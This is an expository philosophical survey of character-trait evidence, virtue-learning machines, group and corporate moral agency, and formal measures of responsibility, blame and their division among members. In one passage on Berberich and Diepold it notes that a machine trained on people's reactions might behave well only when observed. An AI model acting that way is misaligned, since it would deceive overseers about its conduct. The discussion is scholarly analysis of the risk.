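A record of 20 occasions is a good guide to someone's future average, even though any one act is a poor guide to any other. But it is still a fairly poor guide to what she will do on one particular occasion, and more observation would not raise the correlation between her record and a single act above about 0.45. So the reply supports traits understood as averages, but not the robust traits that Doris and Stich question. Ruth's record will help the members a good deal in predicting how well she will look after the petty cash over ten years, but much less in predicting whether she would resist one very large temptation. The occasions must also be of the right kind,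 since an opportunist could look honest if all 20 were audited.

Virtue theorists can also reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Doris and Stich call such a reply "empirically modest", because it makes few claims that an experiment could refute. In Bayesian terms, a virtue theorist who gives it should start with a low probability that Ruth is honest in the full sense, and wait for strong evidence before raising it. In *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, Clarke questions whether people make the attribution error as often in everyday life as they seem to in the laboratory.

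Situationists have made a good case against drawing a general conclusion from one act, such as "she is honest". Their case is much weaker against a narrower prediction, such as how Ruth is likely to treat the club's money when nobody checks the books.

### Machines that learn virtue

Most people who design virtuous machines want the machine to be honest or generous itself. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, also give their machine a way to judge others. They follow the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who thinks that people recognise good persons by admiring them and then find out what the virtues are by studying them. Their version, written in formal logic, has four steps:

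1. A learner admires another agent's act if the act pleases the learner and the learner believes that its utility is positive. An act's utility is the value of the states it brings about minus the value of the states it ends, added up to some future date.
2. An agent becomes an exemplar for the learner by prompting admiration a set number of times.
3. An agent has a trait if she performs the same type of act in at least *m* situations. The program looks for a general description that covers all of them.
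4. The learner adopts the exemplar's trait, and from then on performs that type of act whenever the general description applies.

The program can generalise from very few cases. If a seller is honest with Jack and with Jill, it infers that she is honest with everybody. Govindarajulu and colleagues call an agent "*n*-virtuous" if at least *n* others regard her as an exemplar.

The researchers tested the design in a simulated market, where one agent truthfully described a new item and an old one. A second agent watched, learned a form of honesty, and later gave a true answer when asked about a different item. But the researchers had specified at the start that the first agent was an exemplar, so the simulation tested whether the learner could copy a good person, not whether it could recognise one. The honesty it learned was also rather limited. The agent says what it believes to be true when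 saying so has positive utility, so it may keep quiet about a fault whenever the truth would do more harm than good.

Unlike the programs that only rank acts, this one can evaluate a person. But it does so by counting acts with good results, so it would rate Ruth as equally admirable whether she acted from fear or honesty. A well-meant act that turns out badly doesn't count towards admiration. The definition of a trait counts the occasions when Ruth hands the money in but not those when she keeps it. The program has no corresponding definition of a bad person, although Zagzebski's theory includes contempt. Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no account of uncertainty and that they have yet to say where the utilities come from. Without uncertainty, the program can't distinguish a treasurer who is probably honest from one who is almost certainly honest.

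Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, focus on the machine's own conduct. They combine Aristotle's idea that people become virtuous through practice with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The rewards would come from other people's reactions, from the machine's reflection on its past acts, and from watching moral exemplars. People react only to what they notice, so a machine that learned mainly from their reactions might behave well only when observed.

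Stenseke's doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), also proposes a framework for artificial virtuous agents. It argues for developing moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices they will join. One of its papers places such agents in a tragedy of the commons, where each does best by taking more of a shared resource but all suffer if everyone does. The virtues here are meant to be the machine's own, and learning not to take too much doesn't in itself teach an agent to recognise greed in others.

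A machine that imitates good people needs some way to choose them. It could judge character itself, or it could copy the people its builders picked out, as the agent in the simulated market did.

### What an estimate of a trait leaves out

When Siegel and colleagues replaced harm aversion with basketball skill, much the same updating model fitted participants' predictions. An estimate of κ becomes a moral judgment only when somebody adds a standard, such as that it is wrong to hurt people for money. The standard also has to specify how much of a trait is good. As κ approaches 1, the agent will give up any sum to spare a stranger a single shock, presumably including money that would feed a hungry family. Such a person is not obviously better than one whose κ is 0.9.

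The estimate also doesn't include a person's motives. In Ruth's example, "honest" is only a label for treasurers who hand money in at certain rates, whether they do it out of respect for the members or out of vanity.

Blame requires still more information. If Ruth keeps the money when there is no audit, the probability that she is honest falls to 0.07. But she may have kept it because someone was threatening her, which the two-type model leaves out. If she hands the money in, there is still a 24% chance that she is an opportunist. That might be a good reason for the club to have two people count the cash, but not to reproach her, because she hasn't stolen anything.

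The starting probability raises a question of fairness. Suppose several of the club's earlier treasurers were thieves, so the members give Ruth only a 0.2 chance of being honest. When she hands in the money without an audit, the probability rises to 0.44, whereas a treasurer in a club with a better history would reach 0.76 by doing the same thing. The lower figure may be the better prediction, but Ruth could still complain that the members are holding other people's thefts against her. Bayes' rule can't show whether she is right, because it can be applied to either starting probability.

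## Clubs and businesses as moral agents

Customers who say that the bakery did wrong in selling the loaf might mean that some of its people did wrong, perhaps a director who voted without reading the test results. Or they might mean that the bakery should pay, as an employer may have to pay for an accident that one of its drivers causes. Neither claim requires the bakery to be a moral agent. But the customers might also mean that the bakery itself judged badly and acted on its judgment. This is a stronger claim, because it could be true even if every director had voted honestly and carefully. It also assumes that a bakery can judge and act.

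### A company's decision structure

In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French argued that companies are moral agents. He thought that when we hold someone morally accountable for an event, we assume that it came from something the person did intentionally. A company can therefore be accountable in its own right only if it has intentions that aren't simply those of particular employees. French located these intentions in what he called the corporation's internal decision structure. This consists of a chart of positions and levels that shows who can decide what, and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's own, including its procedures and established policies.

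Under the bakery's chart, three directors decide on sales by majority vote on each premise. Suppose the bakery also has a policy of selling only safe bread. When the directors follow the procedure and the sale fits the policy, French would say that the bakery has decided to sell, for reasons of its own. One director may have voted yes because he wanted to go home, but the bakery's reason is still that the loaf passed its checks. If a shop assistant takes a loaf that the directors have rejected and sells it for pocket money, the act is hers alone.

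French's account works less well when a business doesn't follow its official chart, as when one director settles everything by phone and the others sign afterwards. The structure people do follow would then have to replace the one on paper. A sceptic could also accept the account but deny that the bakery intends anything, since "the bakery decided" may only be short for "the directors decided under certain rules". Anthony Quinton held a view of this kind, which Pettit (2003) set out to refute in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. Quinton thought that people speak metaphorically when they ascribe beliefs and intentions to groups. On his view, to say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are.

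### What the bakery judged and what its directors judged

The bakery's votes are a problem for Quinton. All three directors agree that the sale is justified only if every premise holds, so each director's opinion of the sale follows from his or her votes.

| | Test reliable (p) | Label adequate (q) | Supplier trustworthy (r) | Sale justified (p, q and r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
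| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

Under its own rule, the bakery accepts all three premises and concludes that the sale is justified, even though every director thinks it isn't. So the bakery's judgment can't be a summary of what all or most of its directors think about the sale.

Pettit calls the choice facing such a group the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already described a version of it in courts with several judges. A group can vote directly on the conclusion, or it can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion from them, as the bakery does. It could also accept the majority's conclusion and overrule the majority on a premise, for instance by recording that the supplier is untrustworthy. But it can't follow the majority in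 all four columns, because it would then hold that every condition for selling was met and that the sale was unjustified.

Conflicts like this needn't be rare. Suppose each director accepts each premise independently with a probability of 0.8. All three premises then pass in 72% of decisions. In 20% of decisions they pass even though most directors think the sale unjustified, so the majority disagrees with more than a quarter of the bakery's sales. The case in the table, where all three premises pass but every director rejects the sale, occurs in about 1.3% of decisions. Real directors read the same reports and talk to each other, which would probably make the conflict less common.

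Groups that never vote on premises can face the same problem over time. In one of Pettit's examples, a political party decides by majority in March not to raise taxes, and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to spend more on everything else. One member would cut other spending to pay for more defence, another would cut defence to pay for more of the other spending, and a third would raise taxes to pay for more of both. Each member's views are consistent, but majority votes would commit the party to spending more on everything without raising taxes. Pettit argues that a group with a purpose can't keep accepting such inconsistencies, because neither its members nor outsiders would take it seriously. It has to use some of its past judgments to settle new questions, even when most members would now vote the other way.

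This is also Pettit's answer to a more careful version of Quinton's view. The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed that two people share an intention when each intends that they do something together, each intends it partly because the other does, and both know all this. People could meet these conditions and still agree to follow the majority on every question, which would lead to contradictory results like the party's. Pettit thinks an agent's judgments must be consistent over time, and that mutual awareness doesn't guarantee this.

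In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure for forming a group's judgments on connected questions like the bakery's can meet three requirements at once. The group must reach a complete and consistent set of judgments whatever consistent opinions its members hold, members must count equally, and the group must settle every question by the same rule, based only on the votes on that question. The bakery does not meet the last requirement, since it decides whether the sale is justified without counting opinions about the sale.

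Suppose the three directors of a second bakery all trust the test and the label but distrust the supplier. Like the first board, they unanimously think the sale unjustified, but here the supplier premise fails by three votes to none, so the bakery does not sell the loaf. The two bakeries reach opposite judgments even though their boards have identical opinions about the sale. A model that recorded only those opinions could not predict what either bakery would do. It would need the directors' nine votes on the premises and the rule for combining them.

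But anyone who knew the votes and the rule could work out the bakery's judgment, so the dilemma doesn't give the bakery a mind independent of its directors. A gap between collective and individual opinion isn't enough to create an agent either. If three strangers typed nine answers into a website that applied the same rule, the result might conflict with all their opinions, but they wouldn't have created a new agent. The votes also don't settle whether the directors are blameless. The directors kept the rule, and any of them could have asked beforehand whether anybody thought the sale was justified.

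Any one of the directors could also have stopped it by lying. If Director A, who trusts the test, had voted against it, that premise would have failed by two votes to one. The bakery would then have recorded the test as unreliable, although two of its three directors believed it was reliable. Some critics of group agency argue from cases like this that an observer who treats the group as a single agent responding to evidence will misunderstand it, because its decisions depend on what each member wants and how each expects the others to vote.

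*Accounting for groups* raises a related doubt with evidence about a powerful international regulatory board. The board's way of reaching judgments could violate each of List and Pettit's requirements, and facts about individual members readily explained how. The paper suggests that group agency may take several forms, and that examining how members deliberate can change one's view of a group that first seemed irreducible. Quinton's view still fails despite both objections, because the judgment that Director A's lie produces isn't the one that most directors hold. But the objections do show that the mathematics alone can't establish that a real board is an agent, which also requires evidence of how the board behaves.

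### Which groups meet the conditions

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) defines an intentional agent as one that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. List's reason for thinking that some groups meet these conditions is that social scientists can't explain the groups' behaviour otherwise. If an explanation needs a property, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real, as with gravity. Economists, for example, treat firms as pursuing profit in the light of what they believe about the market, and List remarks that a firm may fit the model of the self-interested rational agent better than any human being does.

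Many groups are not agents on this test. We can explain everything that pedestrians in a street do by looking at each pedestrian. In List's view, even workers on strike are agents only as individuals, although they act together and may share an intention.

| Group | Judgments and aims of its own | How it acts on them | Capacity for moral judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians in a street | None | It doesn't | Only in each person |
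| Workers on strike | A shared aim, which each worker holds | Workers coordinate | Only in each worker |
| Friends who row together | Few, unless they begin to treat past decisions as binding | Whoever turns up | Mostly in each friend |
| Rowing club with a charter and committee | Yes, through votes and minutes | Through its officers | Yes, if the committee can question the club's own rules |
| Bakery | Yes, through its directors' votes | Through its staff | Yes, if someone can raise whether a sale is right |

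The friends who row together are the hardest to classify. Pettit counts even friends arranging a holiday as a group with a purpose, and he thinks any such group that deliberates will accumulate judgments that it must then respect. That seems right for friends who must book within an agreed budget, but less plausible for people who meet at the river on Sundays and go home if it rains. The change from one to the other is gradual, so there may be no exact moment at which an informal club becomes an agent.

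The last column matters because an intentional agent need not be a moral one. A dog has beliefs and desires, but nobody holds it morally responsible. List proposes that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three further conditions. It must be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond to those judgments. It must have the information it needs to assess its options, or reasonable access to that information. It must also control which option it takes.

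The bakery clearly had control, since it could have held the loaf back. It also had access to the information, because its directors between them had doubts about the test, the label and the supplier. It is less certain that the bakery could make moral judgments. The directors vote on the test, the label and the supplier, but the procedure has no step for considering whether it would be right to sell. If they have no other way to raise that question as a board, the bakery may be an agent that pursues profit and checks its facts but makes no moral judgments. It looks much more like a moral agent if someone could say at a meeting, "none of us thinks we should sell this", and the board would have to answer.

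A company could exploit this result by having no procedure for moral questions, to avoid being held responsible. List proposes making such a procedure a condition of operating. Regulators would license powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if their structure made them fit to be held responsible, and could also require them to hold assets or insurance to cover compensation.

### Guilt and the guilty

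List argues that a company can be morally responsible even though it has no feelings. Some people disagree, because a company can't feel guilt. List focuses instead on whether people can challenge a company with moral reasons and get an answer in the same terms. Pettit calls this being "conversable". A company with an ethics committee can accept that it did wrong, compensate the people it harmed and change its procedures, and outsiders can check whether it has.

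This answers part of the objection. Customers who blame the bakery usually want it to acknowledge the wrong and change its conduct, and it can do both. But some also want the wrongdoer to be sorry, and an apology from the bakery can't give them that unless the people who write it are sorry. If blaming always involves demanding remorse, then blaming a company is unfitting in McElwee's sense, however useful it may be, but it can be fitting if blaming involves demanding only acknowledgement and reform. The second view is more plausible, since people still blame a human wrongdoer after learning that he can't feel remorse, as long as he understands what he did.

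List thinks it makes no difference how an organisation comes to respond to reasons, as long as the organisation as a whole does. He grants that a company's understanding may come only from its staff, who do the listening and answering. The bakery case partly supports him. All three directors understood the reasons against selling, but the bakery still didn't respond to them, so a company can lack the ability to respond even when its members have it.

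Blaming the company may also protect guilty people inside it. French and the philosopher Patricia Werhane had each defended the thesis that some of a company's responsibility can't be passed down to individuals, even in principle. Garrett (1989) examined this thesis and saw why people would like it. Critics of a company would have a proper target for their outrage, while its defenders, and any guilty managers, could insist that the managers were innocent.

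The worry is a good reason to be careful about how people use the theory, but List rejects its assumption that blaming the company must reduce someone else's blame. A director who knowingly carried out a bad decision, authorised it or designed the procedure behind it is still responsible for having done so, whatever the company is responsible for. This does not settle how much each director is responsible for in the bakery's case.

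*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues, on more practical grounds, that treating companies as moral agents is a mistake, and that this mistake explains why the movement for corporate social responsibility has achieved so little. It recommends making responsible business a political goal instead. Laws may well influence companies more than appeals to conscience do, but the same is true of many people whom everyone counts as moral agents. List's licensing proposal also combines the two approaches by using the law to make companies capable of moral judgment.

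### Whether a group can have a character

If the bakery can do wrong, it might also be careless or dishonest. The philosopher Miranda Fricker has argued that institutions can have virtues and vices of their own. Her account centres on an institution's ethos, the lasting motives and values that its people hold collectively. An institution has a virtue if its ethos includes a good end and it reliably puts that end into practice. It has a vice if it is at fault because its ethos lacks a good end or because it fails to put its ends into practice.

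Fricker borrows Margaret Gilbert's idea of a joint commitment, which people make together and none of them can cancel alone. A person can join such a commitment as a group member while having other motives as an individual. A member of the rowing club may privately prefer the company of his old school friends, yet sincerely join the rest of the committee in a commitment to open admissions. If the committee keeps to it, the club is fair, even though he would not be fair on his own.

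The reverse can happen in the bakery. Suppose customers' complaints about allergens arrive in an inbox that nobody is assigned to read. Every employee cares about safety and would act on any complaint they saw. The complaints still go unread after new employees replace the old ones. The bakery has a lasting disposition not to notice danger, though none of its staff does. On Fricker's account, its values are good but its practice is bad, and this is a vice if the bakery should have known about the inbox. A bakery that read every complaint but asked only what a lawsuit would cost would have a different vice, because its values would be at fault.

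Selling the loaf shows much less. A single split vote may be an unlucky result of an ordinary rule, and calling the bakery careless because of it would be as rash as calling Ruth dishonest after one mistake in her club's accounts. If the directors learned how the vote had gone and kept using the rule without discussing it, there would be more reason to call the bakery careless.

Fricker's account has some difficulty with large companies, where most staff have committed to nothing beyond their contracts. The lasting dispositions of such a company may lie more in its procedures and bonuses than in shared values. One could say that the company has a character without an ethos, or that "character" is the wrong word for a set of incentives. The first option seems better when the company can examine and change its incentives, because it is then partly answerable for them.

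Even so, if List is right that companies feel nothing, a company's character would lack the feelings that are part of a person's. "Careless", "dishonest" and "unfair" mainly concern what someone notices, says and does, so they apply to companies fairly well. "Compassionate" fits badly, since a person who relieved suffering efficiently but felt nothing about it would lack part of the virtue. It is less clear whether "cruel" fits, because people use it both for those who enjoy causing pain and for those who are indifferent to it, and a company could only be indifferent.

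A company's motives may in some ways be easier to check than a treasurer's. The bakery's reasons may be in its minutes, whereas nobody can read Ruth's reasons for handing in the money. The minutes are good evidence only if the directors didn't write them with a future court case in mind.

### Whether a company can be wronged

List thinks people can hold a company to account but can't wrong it in itself, which makes it roughly the opposite of a newborn baby. On his view, only a being with subjective experiences, or at least the potential for them, can matter for its own sake. Babies, coma patients who may recover, cats and bats meet that condition, but companies don't.

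Yet companies have rights, such as the right to own property and to sue people who break contracts. List distinguishes rights that rest on the holder's own moral importance from derivative rights, which rest on something else they promote. A university, for example, has derivative rights to own buildings and employ staff because society benefits from its teaching and research. List judges disputed rights, such as the broad right to free speech that the US Supreme Court recognised for companies in *Citizens United*, by whether they serve people, and perhaps other living creatures.

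Suppose Ruth keeps the club's money and nobody notices for twenty years, by which time the members have all been replaced. She owes the money to the club itself, since it would be odd for her to send it to the former members, and she took nothing from the present ones, who hadn't yet joined. But the club's claim is worth respecting because people need to be able to pool their money for a purpose that outlasts their own membership. If the club had no members and never would again, it is hard to see whom she would wrong by keeping the money, apart from anyone with a right to the club's remaining funds.

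List's reason for thinking that companies are not conscious is less secure than the rest of his argument. He relies on the premise that consciousness occurs only where information is highly integrated, with massive internal feedback, as in a mammal's cortex. He draws this premise mainly from one theory, integrated information theory, though he thinks others would support similar conclusions. He also notes that Silver (2018) argues for giving companies some moral status. Still, a theory of consciousness would not have to be very strict to exclude a small company, such as a bakery with three directors.

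### Companies and AI systems

List mainly aims to compare group agents with artificial intelligence. Both are nonhuman agents whose decisions can do great harm. He suggests that a group agent even counts as a kind of AI system, one that runs on people instead of electronics. On this view, the bakery's directors carry out a small program when they vote on three premises and apply a rule.

If so, the same questions arise about both. List compares the designers of an AI system to parents, who do much to shape their children but don't normally answer for what the children do as adults. Designers, owners and operators answer for their own part in what the system does, which may sometimes be less than a human being would have to answer for if he had done the same. List would therefore license autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they were fit to be held responsible themselves or if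 some person or company took on full responsibility for them. Nobody should escape liability by blaming the algorithm. AI systems, like companies, could have derivative rights if that served the interests of beings who matter for their own sake.

The comparison can also be used against List. As he acknowledges, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä discuss robots and organised groups together to argue that neither can be morally responsible. Someone who is sure that a machine could never deserve blame, and who accepts that companies are similar, has a reason to doubt that companies can deserve it.

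The parallel between groups and AI systems weakens in several places, some of which List points out himself. A group's judgments and actions depend entirely on those of its members, together with its rules. An AI system's designers only cause it to exist, and it may then run with little or no human help. List and Pettit's theorem concerns how members' judgments combine, and no matching theorem covers a machine and its makers. List thinks none is needed, since nobody would suppose that a machine's judgments consist of its designers' judgments. Groups and machines also differ in how likely they are to become conscious. List considers it unlikely that anyone could organise a company to process information as a cortex does, but he can't rule out that future computers will do so. Such machines might then be candidates for rights of their own, which a company would never be.

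The most important difference between companies and AI systems for moral judgment is in how they can give reasons. A company can rely on its members' ability to understand a moral objection, while an AI system has no members and must have that ability itself. In 2021 List did not claim that any truly conversable AI system existed. Language models now produce reasons for their moral verdicts when asked, but those reasons may be mere imitation, which is the facsimile problem that Haas and colleagues described. Companies have a similar problem, because a spokesman can offer reasons that played no part in the directors' votes. In the bakery's case, though, a doubtful customer could ask the three directors.

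## Dividing responsibility between a group and its members

If the customer did ask, each director could truthfully answer, "I thought we shouldn't sell it." Whether that is a good excuse depends on the accusation. A director helps to cause the sale if their vote contributes to it. A director is answerable for the sale if customers can fairly demand an explanation and expect some effort to put things right. A director deserves blame only if they did wrong without an adequate excuse. Any one of these can be true of someone without the others. The driver who takes the loaf to the shop helps to cause the harm, but doesn't have to explain the bakery's safety checks. A director who joins the board the day after the sale did nothing to cause it, yet customers can reasonably ask her what the bakery will do about it.

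### How much one vote matters

Suppose the rowing club has a committee of eleven, which votes on whether to keep the sponsorship rule. Under the usual counterfactual test of causation, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the committee keeps the rule by 6 votes to 5, each of the six caused the result, because the committee would have dropped the rule if any one of them had switched. If the vote is 11 to 0, the test implies that nobody's vote caused the result, since the committee would still have kept the rule by 10 to 1 if any one member had switched.

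The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by relaxing the test. Roughly, a vote counts as a cause if it would have been decisive after some change to the other votes. They then use the number of changes to measure the voter's degree of responsibility, which is

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before one party's choice decides the outcome. At 11 to 0, five other members must switch before any one member's vote is decisive, so each member's degree is 1/6. At 6 to 5 no other changes are needed, and each majority voter's degree is 1. Members who vote against the rule score 0.

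| Vote to keep the rule | *k* | Degree of each majority voter | Total for the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 to 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 9 to 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |

The last column shows that these degrees do not add up to a fixed total. The total is higher for six members who barely save the rule than for eleven who all want it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) likewise warns that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, although it always lies between 0 and 1.

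Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. A voter whose side wins 1 to 0 scores 1, and so does each of the hundred people who win 100 to 99, though any of the hundred could fairly protest that she wasn't the only one. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. That supports giving a member less responsibility at 11 to 0 than at 6 to 5, but not the exact figure of 1/6 in the first case.

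Responsibility in this sense depends on what actually happened, whereas blame, as Chockler and Halpern define it, depends on what the person believed before acting. Blame is the average of the degrees of responsibility the person might have, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. That man's degree of responsibility is 1 and everyone else's is 0. If each thought he had a one in ten chance of holding the live bullets, each man's degree of blame is 1/10. A committee member who thinks that votes of 11 to 0 and 6 to 5 are equally likely, and votes to keep the rule, has a degree of blame of (1/6 + 1)/2, or about 0.58, whichever result follows.

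If blame depended only on a person's actual beliefs, people could escape it by remaining ignorant, so Chockler and Halpern allow the calculation to use the beliefs a person should have had. A doctor may not know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. If he prescribes it to such a patient and the patient dies, the doctor's degree of blame is 0 given his actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs he would have had if he had read the literature and checked the patient. A bakery director who voted without reading the test results is in much the same position.

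### Whether blame can go missing

Each bakery director voted yes on two premises, and every one of those votes was decisive. So every director has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the sale, though all of them voted honestly and none endorsed it. But the score doesn't show that they did anything wrong, because Director A's vote for the test would have been just as decisive if the loaf had been safe.

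In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), Pettit argued that in cases like this there may be no individual to hold responsible for what the group did, so blaming only individuals would leave out some of the blame. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a group does wrong and the blame its members deserve, taken together, seems to fall short of the wrong. If no member is responsible at all, they call it a responsibility void. Pettit also warned that exempting groups from responsibility would invite abuse. That is a reason to think blaming groups is useful, but it doesn't make the blame fitting, in McElwee's terms.

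Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees think that such gaps, which they call voids, are much rarer than Pettit suggests. Their early draft, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), calls conclusions like his too quick, and *Responsibility Voids* (2011) argues that voids arise only under very restrictive conditions. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte 2021) explains the argument with a hiring committee whose votes have the same pattern as the bakery's. On Braham and van Hees's account, a member is responsible for a group's decision if another eligible option would have been better for avoiding it. A bakery director could best have avoided the sale by voting no on all three premises, and none of them did. So if voting untruthfully is an eligible option, all three are responsible and there is no void.

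The argument depends on the word "eligible". It seems odd to blame Director A for not lying about the test, which A thought reliable. A board whose members lied whenever they disliked the likely result would also be bad at checking bread. If lying is ruled out and the directors can only vote, Pettit seems right that they have an excuse.

But the directors could also have asked each other whether the sale was justified, which would have been honest and easy. If they saw the result while the loaf was still in the building, each is to blame for keeping quiet. Pettit's case is stronger if they voted separately by email and a program released the loaf overnight. Even then, they may be to blame for using a procedure that they should have known would sometimes approve sales most of them opposed. If they had no reason to expect this, the bakery may have been unlucky, in which case it did no wrong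 and there is no missing blame.

There is a real gap only if the bakery is at fault and nobody in it is. The inbox for allergen complaints that nobody is assigned to read is a better example than the vote, since every employee may be doing their job well. Even then, somebody was probably responsible for assigning someone to read it. Gaps therefore seem possible but uncommon, which is close to Braham and van Hees's conclusion, though it doesn't require anyone to have a duty to lie.

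Duijf and Van De Putte study procedures in which a group votes on several criteria and a fixed rule turns the results into a decision. They show that some rules can produce voids even if members may lie. They also prove that when members may lie, no void can arise if passing a given criterion can only push the decision in one direction. The bakery's rule meets this condition, because passing a criterion never makes a sale less likely.

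In an invented example, a bakery's three directors vote on whether a batch of flour has each of three markers of rye. The bakery treats the flour as pure rye if all three markers pass and as pure wheat if all three fail, and in either case it leaves off the label warning of mixed grains. Each director finds a different two of the three markers, so they all think the flour is mixed. But every marker passes by two votes to one, so the bakery treats the flour as pure rye and leaves off the warning.

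Suppose each director thought the others equally likely to vote yes or no on every marker. If a director's ballot mixed yes and no votes, the bakery would then leave off the warning 19% of the time, compared with 44% if the ballot was all yes or all no. Every director's honest ballot was mixed, so lying could not have improved the chance of getting the warning printed. Yet all their yes votes were decisive, so each director still scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, despite having had no reason to change those votes.

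In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) show that, in a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can rule out voids only if it allows responsibility to be fragmented, meaning that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In the bakery, A and B got the test accepted, A and C the label, and B and C the supplier, so a customer can't hold any one of them responsible for the whole decision.

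### The cost of doing otherwise

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative acts, which they thought moral questions would require. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add both. They compare what a person did with each thing he could have done instead. For each alternative, they multiply two numbers:

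blameworthiness = (fall in the probability of the bad outcome) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*.

The person's blameworthiness is the highest value calculated for any alternative. *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs count. If an alternative costs no more than what the person did, the second factor is 1. Taking costs into account explains why people don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death when Bob could have saved him only by dying himself.

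Suppose Director A expects each colleague to accept each premise with probability 0.8. If A votes honestly, the probability of a sale is 0.59. The table uses *N* = 10 and invented costs, and assumes that asking the board a direct question would cut the probability of a sale to 0.10.

| What A could have done instead | Probability of a sale | Fall in probability | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
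| Vote falsely against the test | 0.39 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Vote falsely against the test and the label | 0.26 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Ask whether the bakery should sell | 0.10 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.44 |

A's blameworthiness for the sale is 0.20 if the only alternatives are other votes, and 0.44 if speaking up also counts as an alternative. The formula can represent the dispute about which options are eligible but can't settle it, because someone has to decide which options to list in the first column.

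Intention requires a further test. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if he would have acted differently had the act made no difference to it. Suppose two committee members vote to keep the sponsorship rule, one to keep outsiders away and the other to avoid the bother of interviewing applicants. If outsiders would stay away even without the rule, the first member would have no reason to vote for it, but the second still would. So only the first intends to exclude people.

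Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate ingredients of moral responsibility. One awkward result is that if the malicious member is certain that the other ten will vote to keep the rule, his blameworthiness is 0, because his vote can't change the outcome. They accept a similar verdict about a man who votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway, but add that nobody can really be certain of such things. However, a member who is nearly certain still gets a score near 0, which is hardly better. If all eleven members confidently expect a unanimous vote to keep the rule, each is almost blameless for the outcome.

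### Blaming the group and then sharing it out

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) tries to solve this problem. In its example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, decides that his own restraint would be useless, and overfishes too. The fish die, everyone's prediction was correct, and each fisherman's individual blameworthiness is close to 0.

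Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group. They ask how much less likely the bad outcome would have been if the fishermen had coordinated, and reduce the blame according to how much effort coordinating would have taken. The group has little blameworthiness if no two fishermen speak the same language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing. The rowing club's committee already meets in one room, so it could hardly claim that coordinating would have taken too much effort.

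They then divide the group's blameworthiness among its members, subject to three conditions:

- The members' shares must add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- Renaming the members must not change their shares.
- If a member adds more to the blameworthiness of every possible subgroup in one scenario than in another, her share must be at least as large in the first scenario.

The economist Peyton Young had proved in 1985 that only one method, the Shapley value, satisfies conditions of this kind. It comes from the theory of how people should divide the gains from cooperation. A member's Shapley value is the average of how much they add on joining the group, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

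Suppose Director A chairs the bakery's board and sets its agenda, so A could have stopped the sale more easily than B or C. Suppose also that blameworthiness is 0.4 for A alone, 0.2 for B or C alone, 0.7 for A with either colleague, 0.3 for B and C together, and 0.9 for the full board. The directors can join the group in six possible orders. A joins first, second and last in two orders each, adding 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively to the group's blameworthiness. A's share is the average over the six orders, 0.5. The same calculation gives B and C 0.2 each, and the three shares add up to 0.9. If the eleven members of the rowing committee were alike in every relevant way, each would bear an eleventh of the committee's blame.

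Friedenberg and Halpern work through a larger case in which a committee of seven rejects a bill that everyone agrees should pass. The bill needed four yes votes, but five members voted no. In the starting version, a member who voted no thought each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that *n* members could raise everyone's chance by 5*n* percentage points through social pressure, at a total cost of 100*n*, and that changing her own vote would cost another 2,000. Each of the other rows changes one detail.

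| The member's vote and beliefs | Group's blameworthiness | Her blameworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting version | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure raises each chance by only 3*n* points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Each colleague has only a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Even the member who voted yes gets some blame, because she could have put pressure on the others. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give her 0 for the bill's failure, as it does the rowing club members who vote against the sponsorship rule and lose. Friedenberg and Halpern's answer seems better than this if those members sat through the meeting in silence, but worse if they argued against the rule for an hour. In the third row, the group gets less blame because it could have achieved less, but the member's share goes up slightly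 because her vote matters more.

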